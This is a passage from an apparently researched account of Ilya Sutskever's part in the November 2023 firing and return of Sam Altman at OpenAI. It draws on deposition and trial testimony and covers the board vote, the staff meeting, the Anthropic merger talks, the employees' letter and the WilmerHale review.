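Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner possibly leaving the board with at least Altman, and that "at least at one point" he had expressed support for it. He thought her article was a strange thing for her to have written and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He no longer remembered what its criticism of OpenAI was, but he remembered that it praised Anthropic.

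Sutskever's disapproval of the paper was probably sincere, because he was still criticizing it two years later, when he had nothing left to hide. He could think that Toner had behaved badly as a director and still need her vote. But he may have been humouring Altman, since defending Toner might have made Altman suspicious if Sutskever was already plotting with her.

Removing Toner would not have protected Altman by itself, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have held three of the five remaining seats. It would have protected him if the board had then given her seat to one of his allies.

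Sutskever's reaction to the paper also makes it hard to see him and Toner as a faction united by fear of AI. Toner was criticizing OpenAI for haste that such a faction would have wanted to stop, but Sutskever mainly remembered that she had praised a competitor, Anthropic. Eddy suggested that Toner was too close to Anthropic. She got Sutskever to confirm, rather vaguely, that Toner had once had a connection to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and that its leader, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These connections are weak grounds for doubting Toner's motives and even weaker evidence about Sutskever's.

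Altman's campaign against Toner may have done more to change Sutskever's mind than anything she wrote. The *New York Times* reported in December 2023 that Altman had called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When directors asked McCauley, she said that this was absolutely false. OpenAI responded that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. If Altman called Sutskever, then Sutskever had an example of the behaviour he was complaining about that he could check with McCauley directly, without relying on Murati.

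In November 2023 some people online proposed a more dramatic turning point for Sutskever. The *Journal* had reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI executives were discussing effective altruism in a Slack channel that included him. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The executives were concerned that the press was portraying OpenAI as a company full of effective altruists, and one wrote that the company needed to show more independence. Toner had ties to the movement. According to the theory, Sutskever realized from this exchange that the complaints about her paper had been a pretext for removing a director who cared about safety, and he changed sides.

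It was reasonable at the time to guess that a sudden discovery had made Sutskever switch sides. The *Times* had reported that he took part in discussions about removing Toner shortly before he joined her in removing Altman. People outside OpenAI did not yet know how long he had been considering Altman's removal or that he had written a 52-page memo.

Later disclosures contradict the theory. By the *Journal*'s own dates, Sutskever had recommended firing Altman about six weeks before the Slack exchange. His talks with the three directors, the request for screenshots and their compilation all took place in between, so he was already largely persuaded by the time of the exchange. An argument on Slack in the last two days might have removed a lingering doubt or made the matter feel more urgent, but Sutskever mentioned nothing of the kind in his published testimony.

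## 16 and 17 November 2023: the vote and its announcement

On Thursday 16 November, the day after the Slack exchange, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Field describes the decision as unanimous, though the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, did not know about it and took no part. Altman was speaking at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco that day, according to O'Brien (2023).

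### Why the other three needed Sutskever

Three votes out of six are not a majority. The table applies OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, which required four directors to hold a meeting and a majority of those present to make a decision. It assumes that the three independent directors wanted to dismiss Altman and that Altman and Brockman would have voted against it.

| What Sutskever does | Result |
|---|---|
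| Votes for dismissal | Passes, four votes to two |
| Votes against | Fails, three votes to three |
| Attends but abstains | Fails, with three votes from six directors present |
| Stays away | Passes by three to two if Altman and Brockman both attend, but there is no valid meeting if they both stay away too |

In theory, then, the three could have won the vote without Sutskever if he had stayed away. But they would have had to invite Altman and Brockman, who could have blocked the meeting by not turning up. Altman would also have had time to win over one of the three.

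Sutskever's signature gave the independent directors a majority and let them act by surprise. They did not need a meeting, because four directors could remove the other two in writing and then dismiss the chief executive the same way. The document they signed fits this procedure, although the bylaws may have changed since 2016.

The other three votes were as necessary as Sutskever's. He differed from the other three voters in that he worked for Altman and had been recommending the dismissal since early October.

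Murati, not Sutskever, replaced Altman. OpenAI's (2023) announcement described her as already leading the company's research, product and safety functions, which included everything Sutskever worked on. If he wanted more power, making her chief executive was an indirect way to get it. She could still have helped him, because she shared his complaints about Altman and could have reversed the decision to put Pachocki on his level, but no evidence has come out that she promised to do so.

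### From the signatures to the announcement

On Thursday night, the directors told Murati about their decision. Sutskever texted Altman the same night, asking to talk at noon on Friday. Both details come from a timeline that Brockman posted on X on Friday evening. Brockman was angry with the board when he wrote it, but Sutskever could easily have contradicted these details if they were wrong.

By Friday Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. He joined the video call from his hotel, according to 中国企业家杂志's account of Hao's book. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help.

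Brockman chaired the board but was not on the call (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*). By his own account, he got a text from Sutskever at 12:19 p.m. asking for a quick call, and a link four minutes later. He then learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job, and that Altman had been fired. OpenAI announced the firing around the same time. Microsoft, its largest investor, had heard from Murati only minutes before.

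Sutskever sent both invitations and personally told Altman that he was fired. This may have been practical, because a message from a colleague of eight years was less likely to alarm Altman than one from Toner or D'Angelo. It also made Sutskever the person most publicly associated with the decision. His name appears at almost every step of Brockman's timeline, which thousands of people were reading by that night.

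In the announcement, the board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

Sutskever's memo on Altman was mostly about how Altman treated his executives, whereas the announcement concerned what Altman told the board, which was closer to the independent directors' own grievances. At the 2026 trial, Toner also accused Altman of "manipulation" of board processes, Field reported. The directors may have chosen the narrower wording because it was easier to defend. If they had accused Altman of lying to executives, people would have asked which ones, and the most important of them was Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge.

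The announcement also referred to a "deliberative review process", which had consisted of about six weeks of private talks and a largely unchecked memo. O'Brien began his report by saying that OpenAI had pushed Altman out after a review, and many readers probably pictured investigators and interviews.

At his later deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether the process had been correct. He would say only that it "was rushed", and he blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He did not specify which part was rushed, but he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he presumably meant the final weeks, when the directors could have checked the memo and worked out how to explain the decision. Sutskever was one of those directors, so the criticism applies to him too.

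Secrecy protected the vote but made the announcement much harder to handle. Murati had one night to prepare to run the company. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and seemed uninterested in telling her staff that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it. Toner had reason to blame someone else, since she lost her board seat when the firing failed. But Murati could have made the decision much more credible to employees by telling them what she had told the board. She did not, so Sutskever had to defend it without her support.

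### The staff meeting

By 1:42 p.m. OpenAI was preparing an all-staff meeting, according to a briefing listed in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Sutskever took questions at the meeting. The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* (2023) quotes a transcript in which at least two people asked him whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

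When an employee used the word "coup", Sutskever answered, "You can call it this way." He said he could understand why the employee had chosen the word, but he disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said, which he described as making sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone. Someone also asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world. Sutskever called the question fair and agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it".

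Sutskever was right that the board had the authority to fire Altman. But the employees also objected to the secrecy, and he immediately conceded that point. People outside the company were also calling the firing a "coup". The investor Ron Conway used the word on X that night and compared the firing to Apple's treatment of Steve Jobs in 1985, Lichtenberg and Ivanova reported.

Sutskever's concession helps explain what he did three days later, because it shows him admitting a fault in how the board fired Altman within hours of the announcement, before most of the resignations and before anyone had organized a mass walkout. He may only have been trying to calm people down, but the concession is consistent with his sworn testimony in 2025, in which he criticized the process but did not withdraw his accusation against Altman.

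His appeal to the mission is harder to interpret. He made it long before the lawsuit, so he cannot have invented it for the court. But he was speaking to upset employees who had joined a company with that mission, and it was probably the defence they would accept most readily. He also could not easily give examples of Altman's dishonesty, because most of them had come from Murati, who had become chief executive a few hours earlier.

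The Information reported that some employees took a colleague's question about a coup to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was commercializing the technology too fast and neglecting safety. In his quoted answers, Sutskever did not mention speed, products or a dangerous model.

The idea still spread quickly. At 7:13 p.m. The Information published a briefing headlined "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman". By Saturday afternoon Lichtenberg and Ivanova were writing that a leading theory of the firing was a clash between "accelerationists", who want to develop AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it. Reporters had sources beyond the staff meeting. People with knowledge of the company told The Information that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* had heard from several current and former employees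 that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products.

Those arguments probably took place, but they don't show why Sutskever voted to remove Altman. Many people at OpenAI had opinions about how fast the company should move, but only four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

On Saturday morning, OpenAI told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. This seems to contradict what Sutskever had said the day before, if "the mission" simply means safety. The two statements are compatible if the directors thought they could not protect the mission under a chief executive they did not trust to tell the truth, which is roughly what Sutskever argued at the 2026 trial.

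According to Fortune (2024), a law firm that OpenAI later hired to review the firing also found that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the published summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

Employees did not learn from Sutskever's answers or the Saturday message what Altman was supposed to have done. Others could therefore offer their own explanations, as Microsoft's Kevin Scott was doing by Sunday morning.

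### The first resignations

The board had planned to keep Brockman. OpenAI announced that he would step down as chairman but remain in his role, "reporting to the CEO". The CEO was now Murati, who would no longer have had to worry about Brockman going around her to Altman.

The plan depended on Brockman accepting, in a single phone call, the loss of his board seat and the firing of Altman, his closest ally. That evening he told the staff, "based on today's news, I quit," in a message that Gizmodo reproduced. Earlier in the message, he recalled that the company had started in his apartment eight years before.

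Sutskever should have been better able to predict Brockman's resignation than the other three directors, because he worked with Brockman every day. He may have thought that Brockman cared more about building AGI than about who ran the company. Or he may have been willing to lose Brockman, since he had also sent the directors a memo criticizing him.

Lichtenberg and Ivanova reported that three senior scientists also resigned: Pachocki; Aleksander Madry, who led a team assessing the dangers of new models; and Szymon Sidor, a longtime researcher.

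Pachocki's resignation within hours of Altman's firing complicated Sutskever's case against Altman, because Pachocki was the other person Altman had supposedly misled about how the company would be run. He may not have thought that Altman had lied, or he may have thought it didn't matter much. Altman had also just promoted him, so he had less to complain about than Sutskever did.

Madry, whose job was to look for catastrophic risks, left because the board had removed Altman. His departure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who worried about AI had revolted against people who wanted to sell it. It suggests that concern about dangerous AI did not decide which side people took, although one resignation is not enough to establish what safety researchers as a group thought.

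Sutskever does not seem to have expected the employees' reaction. Keach Hagey wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it "astounded" him because he had thought they would cheer. When Eddy read him that sentence at the deposition, Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer; he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way".

Sutskever would have expected cheering if he thought that most of the staff shared his low opinion of Altman, and indifference if he thought that most of them did not care much who the chief executive was. His own version is probably more reliable, because he was admitting a serious misjudgment either way. The misjudgment is understandable, since he had been discussing Altman with Murati and three directors who agreed with much of what he said, and he could not ask other employees how they would feel without giving the plan away.

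Eddy asked Sutskever why he had expected so little reaction. "That's what I thought," he said. According to Reuters, he testified at the trial that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote, so he may have been slow to learn how strongly people outside the company felt.

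## 18 to 21 November 2023: the reversal

By Saturday 18 November Sutskever had much less power on the board than two days earlier. With Altman and Brockman gone, only four directors remained, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley no longer needed his vote for a majority. If he wanted Altman back, he would have to persuade at least two of them.

Sutskever was also the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, so he had to face the staff, while the other three had jobs elsewhere.

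### The warning that OpenAI would be destroyed

Altman testified that people were quitting OpenAI and that he went to Brockman's house to work out how to stabilize the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He was already having calls with directors about coming back. He was still very angry and thought he would have to "clean up a mess I didn't make", but he was willing to return if some things changed.

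Altman also testified that when the directors fired him, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. He gave this account two and a half years later and had good reason to make himself look sensible. If he did give the warning, Sutskever heard it before the trouble started.

Sutskever said at his deposition that OpenAI's executives met with the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly. He did not date the meeting, but it probably took place over the weekend, because by Monday employees were accusing the board of being willing to destroy the company.

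There was a serious argument for Toner's answer, though it must have sounded callous to people whose life's work was at stake. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and the company was only a means to it. If the company endangered the mission, they could in principle be right to let it fail. A board that would never let the company fail would also have trouble dismissing any chief executive whose staff threatened to leave with him.

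OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether he had thought the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but at that point "the answer was definitely 'No' for me." So he accepted Toner's principle but didn't think things had become that bad. He had just said that he didn't remember his reaction at the time, so his answer is a little less certain than "definitely" suggests.

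His answer is evidence against his having fired Altman to stop an imminent catastrophe. Someone who believed that OpenAI was about to build something deadly under a reckless leader would have been in the kind of extreme circumstances he was describing. But he could still have had serious fears about AI. OpenAI's researchers would have kept their knowledge if the company had been destroyed, and if they had all gone to work somewhere else, the danger might have moved with them.

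### The merger call with Anthropic

The directors were also considering a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the others about it on a board call on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever, who was on the call, remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic taking part. The Anthropic leaders were excited about the proposal but raised practical obstacles, and it went no further. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. He said the discussions continued "extremely briefly".

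Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of OpenAI merging with Anthropic. When Eddy asked why he did not want the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive. At the trial he said more mildly that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, Reuters reported.

Toner has confirmed that the board discussed the merger and also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". That is less enthusiastic than Sutskever remembered her being. It is hard to say how keen she was, because OpenAI's lawyer had an interest in making her look close to Anthropic, and she had an interest in making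 the talks look like ordinary prudence.

Sutskever had a personal reason to object to the merger. In the Altman memo, he had complained that Altman did not firmly refuse when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research. Now Amodei could end up running the whole company, with Sutskever working for him. If Sutskever had fired Altman partly to protect his own position, the merger would have left him worse off than before the firing.

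There are less selfish explanations too. Sutskever had spent eight years building OpenAI and may have wanted it to survive as a separate company. He had also argued in 2017 that no single person should have absolute control over AGI, and combining two of the leading laboratories under one chief executive would have been a step toward such control. Eddy twice gave him the chance to offer a reason like these, and he did not.

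His reaction is hard to reconcile with a campaign to slow AI down. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Toner had praised that caution in October. A director who mainly wanted OpenAI to be more careful might have been tempted by the offer or had mixed feelings, but Sutskever described no mixed feelings about it.

### Sunday: a new interim chief executive

On Sunday the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, who had run the video streaming site Twitch. Murati had quickly started trying to bring Altman back, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that she would decide the outcome.

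Murati's change of sides mattered more to Sutskever than to anyone else on the board, because most of his evidence against Altman had come from her. She had not taken any of it back, and would later repeat much of it under oath, but she now thought losing Altman was worse than keeping him. Sutskever publicly took the same position a day later.

Shear's appointment also made it much less likely that the directors would quietly undo the firing. While they were talking to Altman and had one of his executives in charge, Sutskever could hope that the two sides would agree on terms. Once they had appointed an outsider, bringing Altman back would mean reversing two decisions instead of one. The three independent directors had enough votes to appoint Shear without Sutskever, but this doesn't mean that he opposed the appointment.

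The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, had pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind.

### Monday: the public regret and the employees' letter

Sutskever first commented publicly on Monday 20 November, when he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, that he loved everything they had built together, and that he would do everything he could "to reunite the company".

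He also signed a letter from OpenAI's employees to the board. The signers called for Altman and Brockman to return, and threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless every current director resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them in a new subsidiary. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. The final count was more than 700 of about 770, according to 凤凰网科技.

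Sutskever signed this letter even though he was one of the directors it was addressed to. He was threatening to quit unless he and the other directors resigned from the board, and endorsing the statement that their conduct had made it clear they did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

Resigning as a director that morning would have achieved little. The signers wanted all four directors out, and if Sutskever had left alone, the three independent directors would have had full control of the board. By staying, he could still vote for Altman's return.

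The signers also complained that the board had given no evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Sutskever signed even though he had sent the independent directors 52 pages of such evidence. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in it, and she was the first person to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志. The complaint was true in the sense that the board had shown the employees nothing, but Sutskever and Murati were two of the people best able to tell their colleagues what the evidence was.

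The letter is a poor guide to what Sutskever thought of Altman, because other people wrote it and he could hardly have agreed with every line. In his post, which he worded himself, he regretted taking part in what the board had done, but he did not write that Altman had been honest or that the board's accusation was false.

### Tuesday: the agreement to restore Altman

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Reuters and Piedmont Exedra (2026) both reported from the trial that Sutskever voted for Altman's return. Sutskever lost his own board seat as part of the settlement.

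Sutskever's vote alone could not bring Altman back, since at least two of the three independent directors also had to agree. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and investors led by Microsoft were pushing for changes, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever's change of side on Monday also weakened the three directors' position, because they could no longer point out that OpenAI's chief scientist, who worked with Altman every day, shared their view of him. The board's case now depended on three outsiders who had explained almost nothing. On Wednesday Sutskever welcomed Altman's return in another public post.

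### Saving the company

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he reversed his position because he felt the company "would be destroyed" if he did not act, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Piedmont Exedra reported that he blamed the instability caused by the firing and added, "It was a Hail Mary," an American football term for a desperate pass thrown by a losing team as time runs out.

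Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* connects the phrase to his call for Altman's reinstatement. The phrase fits his situation on Monday morning well, when he had one vote out of four, the board had just installed a new chief executive, and Altman might be about to join Microsoft. It fits Tuesday's vote less well, because by then enough directors were willing to settle.

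Sutskever's trial testimony also matches what he wrote at the time. His post talked about harm to OpenAI and about reuniting it, so he did not invent his concern for the company after Musk sued. The executives had told him directly that the company would not survive, and he had testified that he disagreed with Toner about whether its destruction could serve the mission.

Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about the employees' revolt or Microsoft's plans, CTech reported. So he may have heard the executives' warning before he had much reason to believe it. People who want a decision reversed often predict disaster, and he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. By Monday he had a letter with hundreds of names on it, including Murati's. Learning of these events late would explain why he rejected Toner's argument during the weekend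 but did not publicly change sides until Monday.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was really about to be destroyed. Signing a letter is much easier than quitting, and because the board gave in, nobody found out how many of the 700 signatories would have left. Still, the threat was more credible than most because Microsoft had already offered them jobs. Satya Nadella testified that what began as "a bunch of people leaving" turned into talk of a new company, which worried him. Field and Lopatto reported that he wanted Altman and Brockman at Microsoft instead, so that he could "hang onto the band that created all this technology".

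Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI internally if OpenAI's staff had joined it. It supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and it held a licence to develop and sell products from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's board would have been left in control of a company with very few employees.

Murati agrees with Sutskever about the danger. According to 凤凰网科技, she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. Altman testified that he felt he was watching the company "be destroyed". All three have reasons to say so, because an imminent collapse would mean that Murati and Sutskever were right to switch sides and that Altman was indispensable. But the belief was sensible, since they were among the people who knew the staff best and nine in ten employees were threatening to leave.

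A mass move to Microsoft would have been especially bad for someone with Sutskever's concerns about who would control AGI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, so the nonprofit would have kept the most powerful systems for itself. That restriction would have had little effect if the people capable of building AGI worked for Microsoft. Altman could have ended up leading the same researchers, with no nonprofit board to oversee or dismiss him.

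This argument would have justified bringing Altman back even if every accusation in the memo were true. It is only an inference from what Sutskever knew and had long worried about. In court, he gave the simpler reason that the company would be destroyed.

### Pressure from colleagues

The pressure on Sutskever is hard to separate from his fear for the company, because both came from the same people. When the executives told him that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, they were giving him information and also pressuring him. Employees who signed the letter did both as well.

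Sutskever may have changed his mind mainly to save the company, or because he could not bear his colleagues' anger. His conduct doesn't show which, because the staff were both angry and threatening to leave. Had they been just as angry but certain to stay, he would have had no reason to change his mind for the company's sake, but he would still have given in if he could not bear their anger.

His testimony points to the first, though his post leaves more room for the second. In the post, he talks about love and regret, and he addresses people he had worked with for years. Brockman, once one of his closest colleagues, had quit within hours of the firing, and so had three senior scientists. A plea from Brockman's wife on top of that would have been hard to ignore.

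The report about Anna Brockman deserves some caution. Few people could have known about such a private conversation, and those who did were probably on the Brockmans' side. Even if she did plead with Sutskever, only he could say whether she changed his mind or he had already changed it.

Sutskever also had a practical interest in keeping his colleagues. If they left for Microsoft and he stayed, he would have had almost no staff and could not have carried out the superalignment project. If he followed them, he would have been joining people who blamed him for destroying their company. Bringing Altman back was the only outcome that gave him much chance of continuing his work at OpenAI with the same people.

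### Whether the merger changed his mind

The Anthropic proposal came at about the right time to influence him. He had voted with the three independent directors on Thursday, and by Sunday he had discovered that they were open to the proposal, which he strongly opposed. They had enough votes to approve it without him.

But the merger proposal had probably been dropped before he signed the letter. He testified that the contact took place on Saturday or Sunday and "not on Monday", and that the discussions ended almost immediately because of obstacles Anthropic had raised.

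The call could still have affected him indirectly. Before it, he might have assumed that he and the other three all wanted OpenAI to continue much as it was, but without Altman. The call showed him that they would consider giving it to Amodei. The exchange about destroying the company had already shown, or was about to show, that Toner was willing to lose it altogether. He had relied on these directors though he hardly knew two of them. If he began to doubt their judgment that weekend, he would have been more willing to sign a letter demanding their resignations.

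The merger is therefore a plausible contributing cause of his reversal, but probably not the main one. Sutskever told the court that he feared the company would be destroyed, but he did not say that he had changed sides to prevent a merger. Such a statement would have helped OpenAI's lawyers, because it would have made the board that fired Altman look reckless.

### His stake in OpenAI

Sutskever also had a lot of money at risk. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Shares vest once an employee no longer has to stay at the company to receive them. The figure comes from text messages by Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s OpenAI equity could be worth $100 billion, court records reveal*. Sutskever put his stake at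 about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, Reuters reported from the trial.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever at the deposition whether he had been concerned about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever said. Molo then asked what he had thought it was worth, and Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer. The lawyers argued about it for some time, and Sutskever said he had to obey his attorney.

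His denial is narrower than it looks, because Molo had just directed his attention to "the Saturday after Altman's firing" and asked about his concern "at the time". On Saturday Sutskever was avoiding the internet and did not yet know how many employees wanted to leave, so his answer could be true even if he was worried by Monday. Molo later started to ask again whether he had been concerned about his equity, but withdrew the question before finishing it.

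Sutskever held the same shares on Thursday, when he voted to fire Sam Altman, who had helped make them so valuable. That is good evidence that money didn't motivate the firing, but weaker evidence that it didn't motivate the reversal, because on Thursday he badly misjudged the risk. Suppose he thought then that the firing had a 1 percent chance of making his shares worthless. On a stake of $4 billion, that is an expected loss of $40 million. If by Monday he thought the chance was 50 percent, the expected loss was $2 billion. These percentages are invented, but they show how someone who cared about money could have voted for the firing and then panicked.

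Sutskever's stated reason explains almost everything about his reversal that money would. Saving the company also meant saving his shares, so either motive would have led him to the same post, signature and vote. He had also spent at least a year considering Altman's dismissal, which offered him no clear financial benefit and some risk of loss. If he had put his shares first, he could easily have protected them by leaving Altman alone.

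It would be surprising if his $4 billion stake had no influence on him at all, though he may not have known how much it mattered. But apart from the size of the stake, no public evidence shows that he was thinking about it that weekend, and his only sworn answer on the subject is a denial.

### Regret without a retraction

Sutskever's later testimony fits the careful wording of his post. At the deposition, Molo asked him why the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman. Sutskever asked whether Molo meant the board's reasons or his own for supporting the decision. He had his own reasons for supporting Altman's return, and they did not depend on deciding that Altman had told the truth after all.

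Sutskever confirmed at both the deposition and the trial that he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and he did not say the accusation was wrong. According to Piedmont Exedra, he also accused Altman in the memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". If so, safety was part of his case against Altman in 2023, and he tied it to Altman's honesty and management. He repeated the substance of the safety charge at the trial, two and a half years after helping Altman return.

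At least one of Sutskever's reasons for distrusting Altman did not depend on Murati. According to testimony that Field and Lopatto summarized, Altman told Sutskever, among others, that another director wanted Toner off the board, which that director denied. This may have been a misunderstanding, but nothing between Friday and Monday gave Sutskever a reason to view it more favorably.

Sutskever could therefore believe both that Altman was a liar and that OpenAI needed him back. Many people at the time took Sutskever's signature as an admission that the board had been wrong about Altman. That was a natural reading, since the letter complained about the lack of evidence, and it was convenient for Altman. Sutskever did not correct it in public that week. He had signed to help reunite the company around the man he had accused, and a correction would have defeated that purpose.

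An answer Sutskever gave in his October 2025 deposition suggests how he later came to terms with leaders like Altman. Asked what kind of person would be in charge of AGI, he said that with very few exceptions it would be someone very good at handling power, and that choosing that person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would call a saint to get there. He described this as his view "right now", and what happened when he tried to remove Altman may have strongly influenced it.

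## After Altman's return: departure and sworn testimony, 2023 to 2026

Sutskever lost his seat on the board even though he had changed sides. In late November 2023, OpenAI published a message from Altman to the staff that named the new board: Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever had himself signed the employees' letter demanding that all four resign.

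Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him. He added that they were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Metz later misattributed the second quotation to Sutskever.

Losing his board seat mattered more than the friendly tone. Sutskever still worked for Altman but could no longer vote on whether Altman kept his job, and Altman knew that Sutskever had tried to force him out of OpenAI.

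Other parts of the message suggest that Altman was already planning without Sutskever. He planned to work on OpenAI's research with Mira Murati, and he welcomed back Jakub Pachocki and the two other scientists who had resigned over the firing. He also named 17 people who were ready to run the company in his absence. Sutskever was not among them, though the list included a "Jan", presumably Jan Leike, his co-leader on superalignment. The omission is only a hint, because the list ended with "and many more" and Altman could hardly have included someone whose future was still under discussion.

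### Six months as chief scientist in name

Sutskever remained chief scientist until May 2024, but there is little evidence that he did any work in the role after Altman's return. People close to the superalignment team later told *Fortune* that he had stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023. Brownell (2024), in *'Shockingly painful'*, reported that his LinkedIn profile still listed him as chief scientist in March 2024, although neither he nor OpenAI had said anything publicly about his future. He did not respond to her requests for comment.

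Altman made most of the public comments. In a podcast interview with the computer scientist Lex Fridman that month, he called Sutskever "a credit to humanity" and the November events "a crazy, very painful experience". He said he hoped to work with Sutskever for the rest of his career but could not speak for Sutskever's plans.

Altman had good reason to speak generously of Sutskever in the interview. OpenAI had just closed an investigation into why the board had fired him when the interview came out, and a public quarrel with the chief scientist would have revived questions he wanted to put behind him. He may also have been fond of Sutskever, which would have led him to say much the same things.

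Altman also addressed the theory that Sutskever had seen something frightening. "Ilya has not seen AGI," he said. "None of us have seen AGI." This denial is narrow because a research result could alarm someone without being AGI, and Altman refused to discuss the Q* project. Brownell cites a report by The Information that Sutskever had led the Q* breakthrough himself. If so, Q* is unlikely to be the research success of Pachocki's that Sutskever supposedly envied.

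### The WilmerHale review

The investigation was part of the arrangement that followed Altman's return. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee it and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Sutskever testified that they interviewed him. He was still working at OpenAI under Altman at the time.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, but not the report itself. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. It also found that they believed removing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilize the company.

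The phrase about management suggests that the complaints Sutskever and Murati brought to the directors were an important part of the decision, even though the directors did not tell the public about them.

The finding on safety is fairly strong evidence about the board as a whole, since the lawyers had access to documents and witnesses within months of the event. It is weaker evidence about Sutskever, who was one of four directors. "Product safety" is also narrower than the concern in his memo, where he wrote that Altman had created a bad environment for developing safe AGI.

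WilmerHale criticized the process more than the decision. It found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe" and had not warned the people most affected, made a full inquiry, or let Altman answer their concerns, but that the firing was within their "broad discretion". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the old board had acted in good faith.

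WilmerHale's best-known conclusion was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a limited exoneration, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. OpenAI's original bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause, so the directors never needed to show that they had no choice. The published findings are consistent with conduct anywhere from blameless to quite bad. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement had "accurately recounted" its reasons, which means the directors did believe Altman had not been candid with them, but OpenAI published nothing on whether they were right.

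The committee would have found it hard to rule against Altman. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back, and a harsh verdict would have reopened the crisis that the settlement had ended. They recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. The board did so, expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and gave Altman back his board seat.

At his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He was more guarded about the integrity of the investigation. Although he was still chief scientist when OpenAI announced the results, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge, and he could not remember the law firm's name.

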